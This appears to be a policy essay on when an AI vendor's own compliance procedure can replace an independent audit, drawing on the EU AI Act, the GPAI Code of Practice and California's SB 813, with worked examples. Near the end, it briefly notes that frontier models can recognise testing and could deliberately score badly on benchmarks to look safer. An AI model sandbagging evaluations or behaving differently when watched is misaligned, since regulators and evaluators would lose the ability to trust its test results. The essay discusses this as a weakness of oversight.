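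Somebody has to pay for this work, however. The American Hospital Association warned the FDA against burdensome monitoring and pointed to differences between hospitals, in comments summarised by 24x7. A university hospital has statisticians who can run such a study, but a small rural hospital may not. The association also wants new monitoring standards to exclude decision-support tools that US law does not count as medical devices. That would spare hospitals some paperwork, but these tools can give bad advice too.

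Logs can't show how rejected applicants would have done, so an employer that wants to find out has to give some of them a chance. Suppose the ranking program puts 1,800 of 2,000 applicants below the cut-off, and the employer interviews a random 36 of them without telling the interviewers the applicants' scores. If the interviewers consider 9 of the 36 suitable, the program is probably turning away about 450 suitable people, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 250 to 740.

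An interview is still only a forecast of how someone would do the job, and 36 interviews are too few to show whether the program treats women over fifty unfairly. To find out, the vendor would have to persuade many employers to interview people the program had marked for rejection and to share the results.

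## When a compliance procedure can replace an independent audit

Finding unreported faults costs money, and so does an independent audit. A vendor that has carefully followed a compliance procedure may reasonably ask why it should also pay an outsider. In some cases legislators have already agreed that it need not, though for quite different reasons.

### Replacements that the law already allows

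The AI Act lets the provider of a biometric system use internal control instead of a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, probably because a good standard leaves an assessor little to judge. The text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces fits this reading, because it requires a notified body to assess the part affected by a restriction when the EU has published a standard with one.

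Some product laws offer a similar choice. A toy maker, for example, can declare conformity itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The European Union's 2026 amendments keep this choice for products that contain high-risk AI, because legislators did not want manufacturers to need third-party assessment solely because of the AI. But the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the AI system. The one standard announced by October 2026, on quality management, would not be enough.

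The amendments also let one set of legal duties replace another. To avoid duplicate work, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties it will limit for AI in regulated products where the product's own law protects people at least as well. The comparison is made duty by duty. If a product's law required equally thorough risk management but ignored training data, the Commission could lift the Act's rules on risk management but not those on data. Although this provision concerns legal duties rather than audits, the same principle applies to a compliance procedure that replaces an independent audit, which should cover everything the audit would have covered.

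For general-purpose models, replacement depends on a comparison with an earlier model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must meet three tests:

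- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its new model is similar to a reference model that either passed the code's full risk assessment or was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The exemption can therefore apply even if no outsider evaluated the reference model. This is a weaker requirement than Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) suggests when it summarises the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe".

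The code also exempts developers that search early for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Like the EU's choice of internal control for hiring tools, this exemption is a concession to the shortage of assessors. It is no reason to think that the developer's own tests are good enough.

An early draft of California's SB 813 would have let a company defeat claims for injury or property damage, except those alleging intentional misconduct, by showing that a state-approved private body had certified the AI product. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, the standards would be voluntary, and companies that chose to meet them would get the legal protection. Supporters thought independent experts could keep such standards up to date better than a government agency could.

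In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of that draft, the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a certified developer would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. A company using a certified product would have a reason to avoid looking, since it could lose its protection only if it caused harm intentionally. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and the committee also expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients.

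McNerney agreed to reduce the protection to a presumption of due care that evidence could overturn, and the final law left that out too. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That seems the right weight, because a court can give a careful company credit for the audit and still examine what the company did afterwards.

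### The conditions

A compliance procedure can replace an independent audit only if it matters little who carries it out. This requires a *precise* criterion, so that two competent people who apply it to the same system reach the same answer. The criterion must also be *complete*, so that any system that meets it is acceptable in every respect that matters. The impact ratio at the median score, which New York's bias audits use, is precise but far from complete.

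Other people must be able to *repeat the measurement*, because otherwise an authority can't distinguish a false declaration from an honest disagreement. The European code of practice suggests that developers show a test is repeatable by having independent third parties reproduce it, or by giving the EU's AI Office the data, code and methods.

Repeating a measurement achieves little if the provider can shape the evidence. Any laboratory that tested one of Volkswagen's rigged diesels on rollers would have measured the same low emissions. Some of the evidence has to come from a source the provider doesn't control, such as a product bought in a shop, test cases the provider has never seen, or records its customers hold.

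The provider must also face a credible penalty, one that outweighs the gain from a false declaration even after allowing for the chance of escaping it. That chance depends on whether the regulator has the staff, access and legal power to check declarations and act on what it finds.

The compliance procedure will still miss some faults. Their *harm should be detectable* soon after release, so that someone can report them and the provider can fix them. Until then, the *damage should be limited and reversible*.

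Meeting six of the seven conditions does not by itself justify replacing an audit. Without a precise criterion, a regulator has nothing to enforce, however large the penalty. But when harm is easy to see and undo, as it is for most consumer goods, replacement can be justified despite considerable doubt about the evidence. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, replacement is hard to justify even when the other conditions hold, because the criterion itself might be wrong.

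### What an audit adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the provider's candour. Suppose that vendors develop 100 ranking programs with a serious fault, and that their internal checks detect the fault in 80 of them. Staff report 90% of the faults they detect to the manager who signs the declaration, and she holds those programs back until the faults are fixed. That stops 72 faulty programs. The other 28 reach the market, 20 because the checks missed the fault and 8 because staff did not report it.

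An independent audit that catches 60% of these faults leaves about 11 faulty programs on the market. If staff disclose only 40% of the faults they detect, 68 faulty programs reach the market without an audit and about 27 with one. The audit therefore keeps 17 faulty programs off the market when vendors are candid and 41 when they are not.

In general, if internal checks detect a share *d* of the faults, staff disclose a share *r* of those, and the auditor catches a share *a* of the rest, the share that reaches the market is

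(1 − *d* × *r*) × (1 − *a*).

An audit adds little if *d* and *r* are both close to 1, or if *a* is close to zero.

If the auditor reuses the vendor's test results, she finds none of the 28 faults, because the vendor's tests missed 20 and the vendor left the other 8 out of the results. If she reruns the vendor's tests, she finds the 8 omitted faults but still misses the 20. When a vendor discloses everything it finds, rerunning its tests reveals no additional faults.

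| Faulty programs that reach the market, out of 100 | Staff disclose 90% | Staff disclose 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 28 | 68 |
| Auditor accepts the vendor's test results | 28 | 68 |
| Auditor repeats the vendor's tests | 20 | 20 |
| Auditor uses her own tests, which catch 60% | 11 | 27 |
| Auditor does both | 8 | 8 |

Repeating a vendor's tests is more useful to an auditor than running her own when vendors hide most of what they find, but the reverse is true when they are candid. A regulator usually doesn't know which kind of vendor it is dealing with, so it should want auditors to do both.

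The table probably overstates how well the auditor's own tests work, because a fault that the vendor's engineers missed may be hard for anyone to find. When staff disclose 90%, if she catches 60% of the hidden faults but only 30% of the missed ones, 17 faulty programs reach the market instead of 11.

Whether the audits are worth their cost depends on how long the faults would otherwise last. Suppose there are 1,000 programs, including the 100 faulty ones, and each audit costs €25,000. Auditing them all costs €25 million, or about €1.5 million for each of the 17 faulty programs kept off the market. If a faulty program does €100,000 of harm a month and users notice within three months, those 17 would have done about €5 million of harm, much less than the audits cost. If nobody notices for four years, they would have done about €80 million. Faults in a ranking program are more likely to go unnoticed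 for years.

The calculation above keeps the disclosure rate fixed, but staff may disclose more when they expect an audit. If abolishing the audit lowers disclosure from 90% to 70%, the number of faulty programs on the market rises from 11 to 44, rather than to the 28 expected if disclosure stayed at 90%.

### Why more documentation is not the same as an audit

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how a vendor responds to the prospect of being caught. The vendor decides how much documentation and access to provide, both of which buyers can see, and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. Customers monitor less when changing vendors would be expensive, because they can do little with what they learn.

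The vendor's expected penalty is

size of the penalty × probability of harm × (*p* + Δ).

Here *p* is the chance that the vendor's documentation and the customer's monitoring produce evidence a regulator can use, and Δ (delta) is the additional exposure from independent audits. The vendor provides just enough documentation to make the sale, because more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Burnat and Davidson call it *proxy compliance* when a vendor meets this visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

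In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. Without independent audits, it falls to 0.37 when changing supplier is expensive and to 0.27 when changing is easier. Adding strong audits brings it to zero. By the paper's formula, a Δ of 0.42, less than half of what the example assumes, would be enough to do this however expensive it is to change supplier.

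In this model, documentation can still change what a vendor does. If changing supplier is expensive, doubling the required documentation in the paper's equations lowers the probability of harm from 0.37 to about 0.25 without any audits, because the regulator can use the documents as evidence. A modest Δ of 0.2 with the original documentation lowers it to about 0.19. The two scales are not comparable, and Burnat and Davidson say that their numbers are illustrative.

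In this model, the vendor always knows how to reduce harm and lacks only a reason to. The model can therefore help explain why staff might disclose 90% of the faults they find or only 40%, but it doesn't address the 20 faults that nobody at the vendor detected, which somebody with different tests would have to find. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit can itself become proxy compliance, and that a captured or ceremonial audit adds little to Δ.

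In the model, incident reports and liability for harm can partly replace an audit, since both give the vendor an incentive to prevent harm that doesn't depend on its own documentation. Neither incentive is strong for hiring software. A duty to report achieves little when nobody notices the harm, and the EU withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in October 2025. The EU's revised product liability law covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage of a kind the law covers and a causal link, which a rejected applicant could seldom do.

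### A toy car, the ranking program and a frontier model

Suppose a ride-on toy car has a camera and software that stop it before it hits anything, and a harmonised standard requires it to stop at least 20 centimetres from each of ten obstacles, in 50 trials per obstacle. The table compares the car with the ranking program and a frontier model.

| Condition | Toy car | Ranking program | Frontier model |
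|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and complete criterion | Yes, if the ten obstacles are well chosen | Not yet | No |
| Repeatable measurement | Yes | Yes, once a standard fixes the statistic and the data | Partly |
| Evidence the provider can't shape | Yes, any laboratory can buy the car | Partly, since employers hold some records | Very little |
| Credible penalty | Yes, a recall and lost sales | Doubtful for small vendors | Doubtful |
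| Detectable harm | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes too late |
| Limited and reversible damage | Mostly | Limited for each person, but hard to reverse | No |
| Regulator able to inspect | Yes | In law, from December 2027 | In the EU, but largely untested |

The manufacturer can run the toy car's 500 trials as well as anyone, and an authority can repeat them on a car from a shop. Parents notice when the car hits a wall, and injuries at walking speed should usually be minor. An independent audit would mostly confirm what the manufacturer had already found, so internal control can replace it. The authority should still try a few other obstacles, in case the car has learned to recognise the ten in the standard. If the manufacturer updates the software, the authority also has to check that the car it tested still behaves like the ones children are driving.

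A compliance procedure can replace an independent audit of the toy car because the car has a test and its failures are visible. Regulation alone is not enough. A program that looks for bleeding in brain scans is also regulated, and a predetermined change control plan gives its manufacturer a precise criterion for updates. But a slight rise in missed bleeds is hard to see, so hospitals still need to compare the program's results with their patients' outcomes.

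For the ranking program, the main obstacles to replacing an audit are the missing criterion and the invisible harm. A detailed standard could supply the criterion. If an authority also kept a secret set of test CVs, internal control could replace an audit that only checks whether selection rates meet the threshold. It still could not replace an audit that looks for faults the standard doesn't cover, such as low scores for CVs in an unusual layout.

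A cheaper compromise would be to audit one program in five at random. In the model with 90% disclosure, this directly removes only about 3 of the 28 faulty programs. Most of the benefit would have to come from vendors disclosing more because they might be audited. Even if they disclosed everything they found, about 18 faulty programs would still reach the market. Random audits are therefore a good way to reduce concealment, but they do little about faults that vendors fail to find.

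Frontier models meet hardly any of the conditions. Nobody has agreed on detailed criteria, models can recognise when they are being tested, and the developer runs the computers that hold most of the evidence. If a model helped somebody release a dangerous virus, the developer could not recall the virus. So a developer's own procedure can't replace an independent audit, although the audits available today would also miss a lot.

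The European code's exemption for similar models is easier to defend. If outsiders have thoroughly evaluated one model, a slightly smaller version with the same training and safeguards probably doesn't need the whole evaluation again. But the exemption is weakened by having the developer make the comparison. A model that deliberately did badly on the benchmarks would look safer than its reference model. The code requires test methods that reduce this risk and a safety margin for measurement errors, but the developer applies both.

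If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the European Commission's code also gives the developer six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. Six months is a long time to keep a model in use when the argument for its safety no longer holds.

The exemption would be much stronger if it applied only when outsiders had evaluated the reference model and an outsider had confirmed the comparison. Confirming the comparison should take less time than a full evaluation, for which the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases.

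### Can an audit replace the other checks?

The AI Act does not let the vendor of the ranking program skip the conformity assessment because it has paid for a thorough independent audit. The vendor can use the auditor's report as evidence, but it still has to carry out its own assessment and sign the declaration. An audit that covered every legal requirement before release would amount to a third-party conformity assessment, but the Act does not let this vendor substitute one for internal control, as it does for biometric systems examined by a notified body.

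Much of what the conformity assessment covers is work that the provider has to do during design, and an auditor who did it for the provider would later be auditing her own work. Most audits are also too narrow to replace the assessment. A report on impact ratios, for example, doesn't cover logs, cybersecurity or whether recruiters can sensibly overrule the program.

EU legislators have given audits a larger role for AI systems built into the biggest online platforms. Their amendments describe the Digital Services Act's risk assessments, countermeasures and audits as the "first point of entry" for assessing such systems, while the AI Office keeps its power to investigate. This avoids some duplicate work, but several of the platforms' auditors declined to vouch for their algorithms, so the AI Office could not rely on the audit reports alone.

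Replacing one audit with another is less risky. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to accept, where practicable, reports that a company obtained for substantially similar requirements, if they also satisfy California's own. The agency should check that the earlier auditor examined the same version of the system and had enough access.

An audit is a poor replacement for monitoring. Suppose an auditor examines the ranking program once a year, and an update introduces a serious fault on a random day. The next audit comes six months later on average. If each audit has a 60% chance of catching the fault, it goes undiscovered for 14 months on average, during which the program ranks about 230,000 applicants. Monitoring that rechecks one application in ten could probably reveal a general rise in errors within about a week.

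The auditor's yearly visit is better used to check that this monitoring works. She can find out whether employers really choose the applications at random and whether the vendor has been reclassifying errors as matters of judgement. To rely on her visits alone, a vendor would at least have to leave the program unchanged between them.
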